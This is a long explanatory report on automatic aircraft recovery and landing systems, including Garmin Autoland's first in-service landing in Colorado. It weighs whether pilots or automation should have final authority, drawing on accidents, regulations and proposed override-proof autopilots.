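**Unintended modes.** An automatic recovery needs no switch, so a pilot can't start it by bumping one with a wristwatch. But it would still apply full thrust and raise the nose without the crew asking. A clear voice announcement should help a pilot who, like the Atlas first officer, doesn't know what is happening. It would be less help to a crew like the one at Nagoya, who knew they were in go-around mode and wanted to land anyway. They needed a quick and obvious way out of the mode, and the landing button didn't provide one, although it appeared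 to.

A designer could allow one automatic go-around per approach and require the crew to re-arm the system afterwards. A broken sensor that triggered the first go-around would probably trigger a second, so a repeated command from the same sensor is hardly new evidence of danger. But if the first go-around was necessary and a confused pilot then dived, the aircraft would have no protection. A better rule might allow a second automatic go-around only if independent sensors also showed that the aircraft was descending towards the ground.

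Leaving crews uninformed about a system, as Boeing did, is the easiest of these failures to avoid, because an airline can cover an automatic go-around in its manuals and simulator sessions. But the Japanese commission doubted that routine training could prepare crews for complicated, rarely used functions, because people think less clearly under high stress. Crews would also have little time. The second Qantas crew took 28 seconds to switch off the faulty unit, which was quick at cruising altitude, but an automatic go-around that started at 80 feet would pass its lowest point well before then. To stop a mistaken one, pilots need a single action that they can perform without a checklist.

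**Too much authority.** The simplest protection against another accident like Nagoya is a recovery system that doesn't move the stabiliser. In NASA's simulations the aircraft always reached its lowest point within 10 seconds, so the elevators alone might be enough for the recovery. At the rate the A300's stabiliser moved, 10 seconds of trimming would add about 4 degrees, which the pilot would have to undo. If an aircraft does need trim to recover, the designer can limit it, as in the revised MCAS, to what the pilot can overcome with the column. The pilot must also be able to reduce the thrust, since thrust alone can push up the nose of an airliner with engines under its wings.

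It is harder to decide how firmly a pilot should have to push to stop the recovery. The modified A300 autopilot disconnects at 15 kilograms (about 33 pounds) of force, and Auto GCAS at 19 pounds. Either threshold would probably have helped the first officer at Nagoya, who pushed for half a minute while the autopilot kept control of the trim. But the Atlas first officer also pushed hard against an autopilot that was commanding a climb, and he overrode it. A computer that measures only the force on the column cannot distinguish between those two pilots. A higher threshold would make it harder for a disoriented pilot to dive, but it would also make it harder for a clear-headed pilot to stop a mistaken recovery.

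## What happened when an aircraft landed itself with able pilots aboard?

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air, a small twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure over Colorado, flew itself to an airport near Denver and landed. Both pilots were conscious and could have cancelled the landing with one button, but they let it continue. This was the first real emergency that Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, had handled from start to finish. The landing went well, but the FAA had approved Autoland for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly, and Garmin had given much less thought to situations like this one.

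### From a nudge to a landing

Garmin's mildest protection works while the pilot is flying by hand. In a typical installation, the autopilot's motors start to push the controls back when the bank passes about 45 degrees, and stop once it falls to about 30. They also push back if the nose gets too high or too low. The pilot can overpower the push, or hold down a button to suppress it during a deliberate steep turn. If the aircraft keeps straying past the limits, the autopilot switches on and levels it.

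A second function, emergency descent mode, brings the aircraft to a lower altitude when the cabin air gets too thin. FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, explains that the descent gives pilots a chance to recover before Autoland begins. Some Dassault Falcon business jets have had a similar mode since 2013, but they level off at 15,000 feet and stay there until someone disconnects the autopilot, so the aircraft will still eventually crash if nobody wakes up.

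Autoland is meant for flights whose pilots can no longer fly. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the idea to a Learjet that lost pressure in 1999 and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew. It crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others.

### How Autoland works

Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. It can also start automatically after an emergency descent, after the autopilot has levelled an erratically flown aircraft, or after the pilot has done nothing for a long time. In these cases, the system first prompts the pilot and starts Autoland only if the pilot doesn't respond.

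Autoland waits up to 10 seconds after a button press, and 2 minutes after an automatic trigger, before taking control, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from IFATCA, the international controllers' federation. The pilot can cancel at any time by pressing the autopilot button or the red disconnect button on the control yoke.

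Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator, describes most of what happens next:

1. The transponder switches to 7700, the emergency code, and a synthetic voice broadcasts a Mayday on the frequency the pilot was using.
2. The aircraft normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, so that controllers can move other traffic. It climbs if terrain is close.
3. The computer picks an airport, usually within 200 nautical miles, that has a published satellite-navigation approach. It takes account of the runway, wind, weather, terrain and fuel.
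4. A second broadcast gives the airport, the runway and the minutes to landing. It includes the words "pilot incapacitation".
5. The aircraft flies to the start of the approach, circles down if it is too high, lowers the flaps and wheels, and lands.
6. It brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down its engines. The voice then warns other pilots that a disabled aircraft is blocking the runway.

Autoland cannot follow a controller's instructions. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it also doesn't check for closed runways and may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. The FAA page states that Autoland has no link to the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), but IFATCA reports that it can follow TCAS instructions. The page covers only the three aircraft approved in 2020, so later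 versions may differ.

The Air Current also reports that Autoland cannot go around. If there is a problem in the last few hundred feet, such as a truck on the runway, only a person aboard can abandon the landing.

### The flight from Aspen

A workshop in Missouri had fitted the 1984 King Air with Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Two pilots from Buffalo River Aviation left Aspen at 1:43 p.m. with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure and they put on their oxygen masks. The company's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said emergency descent mode and Autoland then "automatically engaged exactly as designed".

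That leaves out a step. According to the FAA, Autoland follows an emergency descent only if the pilots do not respond to a prompt, and these pilots could have responded. They may have deliberately let the prompt expire, or this installation may have worked differently, since aircraft manufacturers can configure the triggers. Neither pilot had spoken publicly when The Air Current covered the flight.

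*King Air autolands in Colorado*, from the US aircraft owners' association AOPA, reconstructs the rest from tracking data and tower recordings. At 2:05 p.m., the aircraft was level at 18,000 feet over high ground, about 25 nautical miles from Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. The tower was already keeping other aircraft away, and the controller described the King Air as having no radio. About five minutes later, the synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft descended in a wide circle. A minute before touchdown, the controller cleared it to land on any runway, in case someone aboard could hear.

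According to flight tracking, the aircraft landed at 2:19, about ten minutes earlier than the broadcast implied. Either the estimate was far too long or one of the published times is wrong.

The pilots had been talking, but on a different frequency. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes a pilot flying nearby who heard someone on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. Another pilot recorded one of the crew explaining that they could use only that frequency. A third person on the radio told them that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. AOPA found no human voice from the aircraft on the tower's recordings.

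Many early reports, including Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, described the pilot as incapacitated. They relied on the automated broadcast, which is a fixed message and not a medical finding. Townsley said that neither pilot was incapacitated, and both walked off the aircraft without needing treatment. ABC News corrected its story, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025), but an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), still attributes the activation to an incapacitated pilot.

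In December 2025, the FAA was investigating and the NTSB was deciding whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published findings since, and the cause of the pressure loss is also unpublished. The aircraft flew again the day after the emergency landing, at 11,000 feet according to AIN, where the crew would not need a pressurised cabin. That fits an unrepaired fault, but some readers commenting on Niles's article, *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over*, took the flight as a reason to doubt that the aircraft had lost pressure.

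### Should the pilots have left it on?

Townsley said the crew made this decision partly because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why it had lost pressure. He also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which did not let them choose the airport or radio frequency while it was flying the aircraft. US rules let the pilot in command break any rule to the extent an emergency requires.

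The crew needed that authority because the King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may use it too, but these pilots were apparently fine.

Joe and Deanna Casey, married flying instructors, disagree about the crew in their paired columns, *He Says, She Says*. Joe Casey argues that the flight was "not a save", because two able pilots would probably have landed safely anyway. He has run thousands of exercises in sudden pressure loss, and finds that the pilots who cope best take the controls first and use the automation later. He worries that other pilots will learn to reach for a button instead. Deanna Casey thinks the crew made a reasonable choice under stress, with the system already engaged.

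Their views are closer than they seem. She would probably have taken over herself, and she expects future training to teach pilots to do so. His worst students get into trouble by pressing the wrong buttons in a hurry. This crew apparently left a working system alone, so his experience is weaker evidence against the crew than it first appears.

Autoland's reliability is a stronger reason for concern. Airliners that land themselves in fog need two or three copies of key equipment, and their designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this standard would have put Autoland out of reach for most small aircraft. Regulators accepted a lower standard because a flight that has lost its only pilot would probably crash without Autoland. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements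 were relaxed.

That bargain changes when the pilots are able to fly. Let *p* be the chance that Autoland botches the landing, *q* the chance that the people aboard fail to rescue it, and *h* the chance of a crash if they turn Autoland off. Leaving it on is safer only if

*p* × *q* < *h*.

With a dead pilot and untrained passengers, *q* and *h* are both close to 1, so even a system that failed one time in ten would be well worth having. With able pilots, *h* is small. To use invented numbers, if Autoland failed once in 1,000 landings and the pilots missed one failure in ten, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The real numbers are unknown, but two trained pilots could quite possibly do better by hand, even in icing.

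The value of *q* depends on what the pilots know. The flight manual omits the fact that Autoland cannot go around, so a crew might wait for it to do so. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots supervising the system.

The crew had most reason to leave Autoland on in the first few minutes, while they were putting on masks and working out what had happened. They had less reason once they were level at 18,000 feet with oxygen and well over ten minutes left to fly. By then they could have cancelled Autoland, spoken to the controllers and flown an ordinary instrument approach.

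### What should it tell controllers?

In response to the false broadcast, controllers cleared the airspace, fire crews drove out to the runway, and the tower told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a loss of pressure in icing is an emergency. But if the crew had been able to talk to the tower, they could have discussed which runway to use, and perhaps taxied clear after landing.

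Garmin designed the cockpit screens for frightened passengers, partly to keep them from touching the flight controls and the disconnect button. In a 2020 notice, the FAA warned controllers that their calls to the aircraft might go unanswered. Both the screen design and the warning make sense if nobody aboard can fly.

A simple improvement would be to broadcast only what the computer can detect, which is that Autoland is active and whether anyone has responded to a prompt. A conscious pilot could then press a button to add that the crew can fly, and choose a frequency without cancelling the landing. Controllers should still clear the runway, since a pilot who is short of oxygen may feel well.

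IFATCA reports that advisers to SOLO, a European research project, met in the same month as the Colorado landing and discussed a special transponder code for pilot incapacitation. The code would help controllers spot such an aircraft immediately. But if Autoland set it automatically whenever it engaged, the King Air would have repeated by transponder its false message that the pilot was incapacitated.

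### Who is accountable?

Under US rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight, even when Autoland is flying. According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. Anna Dietrich, an aircraft certification consultant, told the site that only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

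Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for whole flights, asks what information and capability people need before anyone can hold them accountable. The King Air pilots had one important capability, which was to turn Autoland off. It is fair to hold them responsible for leaving it on. But it would be unfair to blame them alone if they had been caught out by a limit that the manual left out. Garmin wrote the software and the FAA approved the manual's wording, so they would share responsibility for that. (Whether a pilot should always be able to turn such a system off is a wider dispute.)

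### 2,500 aircraft and one landing

Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 250 of them are retrofits. Four more models gained approval in 2026. The Epic E1000 AX and Pilatus PC-12 PRO are single-engine turboprops, and Embraer's Phenom 300EV and the HondaJet Elite II are the first twin-engine jets with the system. Garmin expects approvals for three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali in 2027. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that a competitor, Skyryse, plans a version that would also work in helicopters, but has set no date.

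Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counts only one real-world activation, which leaves out at least one partial case. In September 2024, an unidentified object hit a Cirrus Vision Jet on approach to Austin, Texas. The pilot reported that the impact had triggered Autoland, and IFATCA cites preliminary data showing two activations of 10 seconds each, but the pilot landed the aircraft.

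Joe Casey estimates that aircraft with Autoland had flown about 250,000 hours by December 2025, assuming each flew 150 hours a year. On the same assumption, the growing fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours by October 2026. One complete activation in that time suggests that Autoland very rarely takes over and lands when nobody wants it to, and that the emergency it was built for is rare.

The Colorado landing is good evidence that the whole sequence can work outside a test, in a 41-year-old aircraft with a real fault and with controllers who were not expecting it. But a single landing is almost no evidence of how often Autoland would fail. The two pilots were conscious throughout, though Autoland might have saved them if they had put on their masks more slowly and passed out.

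An automatic landing would not necessarily have saved lives even if the pilot was incapacitated, because a passenger might have landed the aircraft safely. A passenger did so in another King Air in 2024 after the pilot died of cardiac arrest in flight, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026).

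## Who should have the last word, the pilot or the aircraft?

A pilot can cancel or overpower almost every automatic recovery now in service, as the King Air crew over Colorado could have done with one button. Pilots' associations want to keep it that way. Some engineers and researchers disagree, because a pilot who badly needs a recovery may be confused enough to cancel it. The law gives the captain final authority over a flight, but it does not require aircraft to be designed to carry out every command. Since 1988 Airbus has sold airliners with limits that pilots cannot override, however hard they push or pull the stick.

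### The case for the pilot

IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) sets out the strictest version of this view. The international pilots' federation wants pilots to know the status of every system that can move the control surfaces or change the thrust, and to be able to take full control whenever they choose. This applies in manual flight as well as on autopilot, so on a plain reading it covers both Airbus's limits and any future automatic go-around.

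Pilots took much the same position long before such systems existed. In *Automation of the Flight Path*, Oliver, Hoagland and Terhune (1982) wrote that the US Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) would accept automation of a flight-critical task only if the pilot had enough information to judge the result and could take over by hand.

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, gave the best-known justification for giving the pilot the last word in the 1990s. He argued that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight and so must be in command, and that nobody can command a machine without knowing what it is doing. African Pilot (2026) reports that IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, also link accountability to authority in their joint position on AI.

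Pilots also point to emergencies that no designer foresaw. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* describes pilots as the people who step in when automation encounters something new or ambiguous. *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism* (Richard, 2003) reports that Duane Woerth, then ALPA's president, said any component will fail at some point, at the worst time, and the crew must be able to overcome the failure.

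These arguments are strong when the pilot is conscious, has time to think and wants to land safely. The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, because responsibility can move with control. If a computer takes over for ten seconds, its manufacturer can be responsible for what the aircraft does in that time.

### The case for hard limits

Airbus's limits restrict how a pilot can fly an aircraft but not where. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) reports that Airbus believes these limits let pilots get the most out of the aircraft more consistently, with less risk of over-controlling it. Even some opponents of automatic control accept limits of this kind. An airline pilot interviewed for Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) would accept a computer that prevents a stall, but not one that "takes navigation into its own hands".

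Boeing treats the pilot as the final authority, so pilots can override its soft limits by pulling harder on the controls. The best argument for this is that a pilot may need to exceed the computer's limits in an emergency, and the aircraft may be able to survive it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled out of control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, twice the A320's limit, and landed with bent wings and everyone alive. But that 747 had no computer to stop it from rolling over, and an aircraft with hard limits might never have needed the 5 g pull.

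Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport aircraft from 1993 to 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled soon after this period, but both times faulty sensors had stopped the stall protection from working properly. This record supports stall protection in general, although fly-by-wire aircraft were also newer and made fewer of the flights. It doesn't settle the argument between Airbus and Boeing, because both build fly-by-wire aircraft with stall protection.

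### The case for the last few seconds

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine should sometimes take control without asking, because people can be too late even when they understand the danger. Their worked examples come from driving. Let *d* be the chance that a car's computer recognises a danger ahead, *m* the chance that it notices the driver isn't braking, and *r* the chance that a driver who hears a warning brakes in time. Then

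chance that a warning prevents the crash = *d* × *m* × *r*

chance that automatic braking prevents it = *d* × *m*.

If *d* and *m* are both 95 per cent and *r* is 60 per cent, the warning prevents 54 per cent of crashes and the automatic brakes prevent 90.

The computer would brake needlessly exactly as often as it would warn needlessly, and needless braking is worse because the car behind may hit you. Waiting longer reduces these errors because the computer can gather more evidence. Waiting also lowers *r*, but automatic braking doesn't depend on *r*, so the computer can wait, as Auto GCAS does.

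Inagaki and other colleagues also tested drivers in a simulator, with a computer that never made a mistake. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked their lane changes, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept help with something they have failed to do but resist being stopped from doing something they want to do.

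If pilots react the same way, an automatic go-around will be harder to accept than an automatic pull-up. An unconscious F-16 pilot has failed to act, whereas an airline captain at 500 feet is trying to land and the computer would be stopping him. He might resent that even if the computer were always right. Inagaki and Sheridan propose letting the human overrule the machine by applying extra force, much as Boeing does.

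Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports that Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, objects to the whole idea of a machine that "grabs the controls" while people watch. She wants designers to plan how people and machines will share the work. A ten-second pull-up leaves little work to share, but her criticism fits Autoland well, because the King Air pilots could not even change the radio frequency without cancelling the landing.

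### What the law requires

International rules and US law give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. This settles disputes between people, so a captain can, for example, refuse a controller's instruction or overrule the airline's operations office. These provisions do not specify how the controls must respond to the pilot, which is why Airbus's hard limits are legal.

Certification rules are more specific about autopilots. *Flight guidance system*, section 25.1329 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires quick-disconnect buttons on both control wheels. It also prohibits the autopilot from creating a hazard when the crew applies force against it, which happened at Nagoya. Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrust is on. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the pilot pressed the disconnect button and the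 autopilot stayed on.

The FAA adopted this version in 2006, nine years after its advisers received the task of harmonising it with Europe's rule. The European counterpart, CS 25.1329, now has essentially the same requirements. The looser standard for light aircraft, *Automatic pilot system* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, let the manufacturer choose between a quick disconnect and an autopilot that one pilot could overpower.

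The airliner rule also limits the disturbance when an autopilot disconnects. The disturbance must be minor in normal conditions, and even in rare or abnormal ones, recovering from it must not take "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". That standard could be hard to meet in an automatic go-around, because a pilot who cancelled one at its lowest point would take over an aircraft that was slow, close to the ground and pitching up under full thrust.

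A manufacturer might avoid some of these requirements by building the go-around into the flight controls as a protection instead of an autopilot mode. The aircraft would fly the same manoeuvre either way, but 25.1329 covers only flight guidance, so the pilot might get no disconnect button. Regulators would probably write special conditions to cover such a protection.

### US Airways 1549: the last 50 feet

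On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 struck geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. In the NTSB's simulations, pilots reached an airport only if they turned towards it immediately after the strike. The one attempt with a realistic 35-second delay failed.

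Sullenberger's aircraft was too slow as it neared the Hudson, flying 15 to 19 knots below its lowest selectable speed in the last 200 feet. Stall protection was active from 150 feet down. He pulled the stick back progressively below 100 feet and held it fully back in the last 50, but the nose rose less than he commanded. According to the investigators' performance study, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, the pitch rose from 9.5 degrees to 11 and then settled back to 9.5, although the stick was fully back for the last two seconds.

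The software was damping a phugoid, a slow cycle in which an aircraft trades speed for height and back again. The damping weakened Sullenberger's commands, although the wing could still have produced more lift. At touchdown, the angle of attack was between 13 and 14 degrees, below the protection's maximum of 17.5.

FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes this as protection that "inhibited the flare". The NTSB agreed that the software had weakened the inputs, but concluded that the aircraft gave its maximum performance for its weight and configuration. These readings conflict if "maximum performance" means the most the wing could do, but not if it means the most the software would allow at that speed.

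The unused angle of attack might have softened the impact. If it had added lift equal to a tenth of the aircraft's weight for two seconds, the descent would have slowed by about 6 feet per second. The aircraft was descending at about 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water, fast enough for the impact to tear open the rear fuselage. But without the protection, the captain, who was already flying slowly and under extreme stress, could easily have pulled back too far and stalled. The low-speed warning probably didn't sound because 15 ground proximity alerts took priority over it.

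AVweb's *Saint Sully* describes writer William Langewiesche's argument that fly-by-wire gave the crew critical help in the Hudson ditching. In *Famous Name in Aviation Literature Addresses Hudson Ditching*, Phelps reports that the first officer, Jeff Skiles, shrugged when asked about this. The NTSB asked for pilots to learn that the fly-by-wire protection can weaken their inputs, but it did not ask Airbus to remove that protection.

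Sullenberger had kept the protection working by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that supplies electricity, well before the checklist called for it. If the crew had followed the checklist in order, they would have run out of time before that step, and the aircraft would have lost its normal control laws. So the flight supports both the pilots' case for judgement and Airbus's case for limits.

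This evidence is much weaker support for an automatic recovery that nobody can stop. The NASA prototype would have tried to abort the landing and climb with two dead engines.

### Germanwings 9525: the pilot as the threat

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out, set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, and let the aircraft descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

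Airbus's limits did not prevent the descent, because it was smooth and well within them. The "pull up" warning sounded for about the last 25 seconds, and the co-pilot ignored it. An automatic terrain escape would have forced him to act if he still wanted to crash, but he could have stopped the manoeuvre in a second with an ordinary disconnect button.

The captain could not get into the cockpit. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that an attacker could not break down. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, but a pilot inside could block it for several minutes, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it. The lock worked as designed, and it gave the co-pilot the last word over his captain. A recovery system that nobody aboard can override would have the same weakness, because it would give the last word to whoever can switch it on or alter its software.

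### Autopilots and walls that no pilot could override

Boeing sought a patent for an "uninterruptible autopilot" designed to stop hijackings (Cameron, Krothapalli and colleagues, 2004, *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*). The crew could engage it with a button, and so could people on the ground, such as those at an airline or the FBI. It could also engage itself if a sensor detected someone pounding on the cockpit door.

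The system would then disconnect the pilots' controls, draw power through a route that bypassed the circuit breakers they could reach, and fly to a preselected airport and land. Cameron and colleagues wanted to remove human decisions that a hijacker could influence. A crew might open the cockpit door to save a passenger's life, but a hijacker would gain nothing by threatening people who could not control the aircraft.

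The door sensor might have saved Flight 9525, because the captain, who was locked out of the cockpit, hit the door hard in the last minutes. The inventors had imagined attackers outside the cockpit and a loyal crew inside, but the sensor would still have taken control from the co-pilot, who was deliberately crashing the aircraft. It could also take control from a good crew if a drunk passenger kicked the door.

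The power supply is a more serious problem because crews pull circuit breakers to isolate equipment that is faulty or on fire, and this equipment is designed so that they can't. The radio link could let a hacker, or an attacker in a control centre, take command of an aircraft without the pilots being able to stop them. The separate radio channel proposed in the patent application would make interference harder but would not protect against an insider.

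These risks have to be very small because the threat is rare. Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner about once every five years, roughly the pace since the late 1990s if you count some disputed cases. At 39 million flights a year, that is one crash in about 195 million flights. Even if the system stopped every one, it would have to cause crashes less often than that to do more good than harm. The limit would be looser if the system also prevented hijackings, but locked doors already prevent most of those.

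Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a milder system called soft walls. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing's research division, Phantom Works, was working on it with the university. The aircraft would carry a map of forbidden airspace, such as the area over a city centre. As it approached a boundary, the control system would start to steer it away, gently at first. A pilot who kept steering towards the zone would feel increasing resistance until the aircraft turned away despite the pilot's input.

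An aircraft flying straight at the wall would have to start turning well before it. At speed *V* and bank angle φ, the radius of the turn is

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ).

At 250 knots and 25 degrees of bank, that is about 3,600 metres, or 2 nautical miles.

Lee left the pilot as much control as possible outside the zones, and avoided a radio link because someone could jam or hack it. But he ruled out an off switch because a hijacker would use it. He told Salon that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue. Seven years later, Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson about a mile from Fifth Avenue. A wall with a mile's margin around midtown Manhattan would have covered that stretch of river.

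Lee also acknowledged that someone aboard could jam the satellite signal that told the aircraft where it was. If an engine caught fire near a zone, the software might feed it more fuel to turn away, when a pilot would cut the fuel off. When Woerth objected that every component fails, Lee replied that people are less reliable than computers. That may be true on average, but a faulty soft wall could override a competent pilot, and there would be no second person to catch the error. In the VISTA flights two decades later, Singletary and colleagues showed that software can hold a real jet behind an invisible boundary, but they did not have to decide where to draw one around a city.

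### Comparing overrides

The systems in service leave the pilot much more control than these proposals would.

| System | Trigger | Authority | Means of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warnings (GPWS, EGPWS) | Dangerous closeness to the ground | Voice and lights only | Ignore, silence or switch off |
| Airbus hard limits | Pilot's command would exceed a limit | Caps the command | No force override, but crew can switch off computers |
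| Boeing 777 soft limits | Steep bank or approaching stall | Makes the controls heavier | Push or pull harder |
| Stick pusher | Angle of attack close to the stall | Pushes the column forward | Overpower it or press a button |
| Airbus alpha floor | High angle of attack | Full thrust | Disconnect button on the thrust levers |
| Boeing autothrottle wake-up | Speed well below the minimum | Adds thrust | Hold the levers back or disconnect |
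| Revised MCAS | Both sensors show a high angle of attack | One limited nose-down trim | Pull the column, trim back or cut off the trim |
| Airbus automatic TCAS | Collision advisory with autopilot on | Climb or descent | Disconnect button or sidestick |
| A350 emergency descent | Thin cabin air and no response to a countdown | Descent to breathable air | Disconnect or select another mode |
| Auto GCAS | Predicted recovery path touches the terrain buffer | Roll and 5 g pull, no throttle | Switch on the stick, 19-pound push, or off switch |
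| Garmin Autoland | Button, or no response to prompts | Whole flight to a stop | Autopilot or disconnect button |
| NASA go-around prototype | Predicted low point below 50 feet | Pitch, roll and full thrust | None in the research version |
| Uninterruptible autopilot (proposed) | Suspected hijacking | Whole flight | None aboard |
| Soft walls (proposed) | Approach to forbidden airspace | Steers away, as hard as necessary | None |

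A disconnect button is quick to use, and every airline pilot knows where it is. But pilots learn to press it whenever the autopilot does something odd, and an automatic go-around would seem very odd to a crew that expected to land, so they might press the button.

Overriding an autopilot by force is more instinctive than pressing a button. Dynon, which makes autopilots for light aircraft, gives the example of a pilot who sees another aircraft and swerves without having to think (Dynon, 2014). The motors in its autopilots give way when the pilot pushes or pulls hard enough, and the pilot can also cut their power. *SE032*, an airliner safety programme, recommends autopilots that yield to significant manual force. But the Nagoya and Atlas crashes showed that an autopilot cannot detect why a pilot is pushing on the controls.

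An off switch is useful when the crew knows beforehand that a system will interfere, as in a planned landing outside an airport, but much less useful in a sudden emergency. US Airways had a ditching checklist with a step to turn off the terrain alerts. The crew of Flight 1549 were using a longer checklist whose ditching section omitted that step, and they never reached that section.

Limiting how long or how often a system can act reduces the damage from a fault, and automatic return gives control back to the pilot when the danger has passed. But both can leave an incapacitated pilot unprotected. If the student pilot in the F-16 over Arizona had stayed unconscious, the jet might have dived again and needed a second recovery. In that case, a limit of one activation per event, which made MCAS safer, would have prevented the second recovery, and he would have died.

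### The surprised pilot and the mistaken pilot

An easy override protects a pilot from a faulty computer, but it also lets a mistaken pilot cancel a recovery that would have saved the aircraft. Suppose a system activates 1,000 times. In 900 cases, the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The other 100 activations are wrong, and 10 of them will end in a crash unless the pilot cancels. If pilots cancel 90 per cent of the wrong activations and, because they are surprised, 5 per cent of the right ones, the override prevents 9 crashes and causes 45.

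Now suppose only 100 activations are right and 900 are wrong, 90 of them dangerously so. The same override would prevent 81 crashes and cause 5. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the best override depends on how often the system is right. Auto GCAS probably resembles the first case because it acts so late. A go-around at the 500-foot gate resembles neither case, because crashes would be rare whether the aircraft landed or went around. An easy override would therefore add little risk there, but it would also let a determined captain land anyway.

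A crew might readily cancel a correct intervention. The Karachi captain answered the wheels-up warning with "Cancel it", and if the aircraft had started a go-around instead of just warning him, he would quite possibly have pressed the disconnect button.

One compromise is to let the pilot override the computer in some directions but not others. For the first ten seconds of a go-around, long enough for the aircraft to pass its lowest point, the pilot could pull up harder or turn but could not push the nose down. That would stop a pilot with the Atlas first officer's illusion from diving. It would frustrate a crew like the one at Nagoya, but if the computer did not move the stabiliser, they would climb safely and could cancel the go-around a few seconds later.

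The lock would need exceptions, because a pilot must be able to push the nose down immediately if the aircraft is about to stall or its engines have failed. The computer would have to detect both situations from its own sensors, and a faulty angle-of-attack reading could release the lock when the pilot most needed it or keep it engaged during a real stall.

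## How could anyone show that automatic intervention does more good than harm?

A manufacturer would have to show that an automatic go-around prevents more accidents than it causes, and that its faults are rare enough for a regulator to approve it. Test flights alone can't show either, because the accidents are too rare. Engineers instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

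### A safety case for an automatic go-around

A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to test. For a system like the NASA prototype, the claim might be that, on one type of airliner and at airports in the system's database, it prevents more deaths than it causes, and that no fault in it is likely to bring down an aircraft in the life of the fleet. Engineers then divide this into smaller claims, find evidence for each, and write down the assumptions the evidence depends on.

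| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The computer recognises approaches that would end in a crash | Replays of past accidents, simulated approaches | Future accidents will resemble these |
| Its go-around clears the ground | Simulations checked against test flights | Weight, wind and engine response are close to the model's |
| It rarely acts when the crew would have landed safely | Recorded airline flights | The recordings cover the airports and weather it will meet |
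| Crews come through a needless go-around safely | Simulator sessions with crews who don't expect one | Crews react the same way in a real aircraft |
| Faults do not start a dangerous manoeuvre | Fault analysis and testing | Backup parts don't share a weakness |
| Pilots don't fly less carefully because they have it | Flight data from before and after installation | Nothing else changed at the same time |

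A reviewer should spend most of their time on the right-hand column. The three flight-control computers on Qantas 72's A330 shared one flawed rule for checking data, though they would have looked like good evidence for the fifth claim.

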